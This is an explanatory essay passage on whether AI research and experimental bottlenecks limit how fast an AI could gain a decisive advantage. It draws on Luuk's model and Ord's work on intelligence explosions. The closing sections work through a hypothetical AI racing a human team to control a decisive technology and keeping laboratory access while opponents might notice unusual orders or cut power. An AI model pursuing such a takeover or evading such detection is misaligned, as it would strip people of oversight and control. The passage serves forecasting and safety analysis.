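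Every agent in the model also follows the same route. In the simulations, agents at all levels of intelligence confirmed about the same number of hypotheses and reached about the same final result. A stronger agent couldn't discover a shortcut that halved the steps, or an invention that a weaker agent would never reach. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, new ways of combining earlier results, and competition between agents.

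It also leaves out agents that become more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies AIs that build better AIs, and especially how long each round takes. Suppose each round raises an AI's ability from A to A + A². Starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If every round takes at least six months, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, but those four rounds could still take as little as two years.

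Infinite growth within a fixed period would require ever shorter rounds. If the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could keep shrinking towards zero length. His result therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts but allows growth faster than exponential, though he adds that it is unclear what A should measure.

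Training a new model can take months, and a limited supply of computers restricts how many experiments researchers can run at once. Even so, Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AIs able to do all AI research could create far more advanced ones within months, without any extra computing power. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AIs improving AI to matter less. He wrote in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would keep getting smarter quickly but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect.

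### Simulated experiments and parallel tests

An AI could avoid much of the delay from physical tests if it had simulations it could trust. Suppose a project needs ten physical tests in a row, each taking 100 hours. If the AI can replace nine of them with simulations that take an hour each, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 109. The remaining physical test takes 100 of those hours, so even instant simulations would save only nine more.

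Developers have already used simulation alone to train some AIs to control robots. Training this way is harder when the simulation has to follow a chaotic system for a long time, or when nobody has measured the facts it needs. Luuk says that someone also has to check a new method against reality before relying on it. He grants that later tests could then become much faster. His model doesn't allow for this because it fixes the time per test.

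Running tests in parallel can shrink the stronger agent's advantage. Suppose 10% of hypotheses are productive, as before, but both agents can now test ten at once, choosing each one independently. Each hypothesis the weaker agent chooses has a 19% chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. The stronger agent is almost certain to have at least one success. Its speed-up falls from 4.8 to about 1.1, because the weaker agent can make up for poor choices by testing many hypotheses at once.

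Parallel testing favours whoever has the most laboratories, and for now people own them. If the AI alone could run ten tests at once, its advantage would grow. But parallel tests don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when researchers must wait a year to see whether a treatment is safe.

### Why a bounded advantage may still be enough

Luuk's argument is mainly against a fast takeover, by which he means one that takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. An AI that needed three months would be slow by this standard, but it could still win if it were faster than its opponents.

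Suppose an AI and a human team must each make ten discoveries, one after another, to gain control of a decisive technology, and each test takes a week. If 10% of hypotheses are productive, then with the scores from Luuk's example the AI needs about 11 weeks on average and the team about 53, so the team would lose even with a six-month head start.

The result changes if the team has good AI tools of its own. If these raised its score from 0.1 to 0.5, the team would need about 18 weeks, and an eight-week head start would let it finish first. The outcome depends on the gap between the AI and its best-equipped opponents, which could be small if several companies have similar systems. Ord warns that AIs building better AIs could widen the gap between the leader and a rival only a few months behind.

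The AI would also have to keep access to its laboratory for all 11 weeks. The need for experiments would give its opponents time to notice unusual orders for materials, refuse an authorization or cut off the power. But they would have to recognize the danger before the last test.
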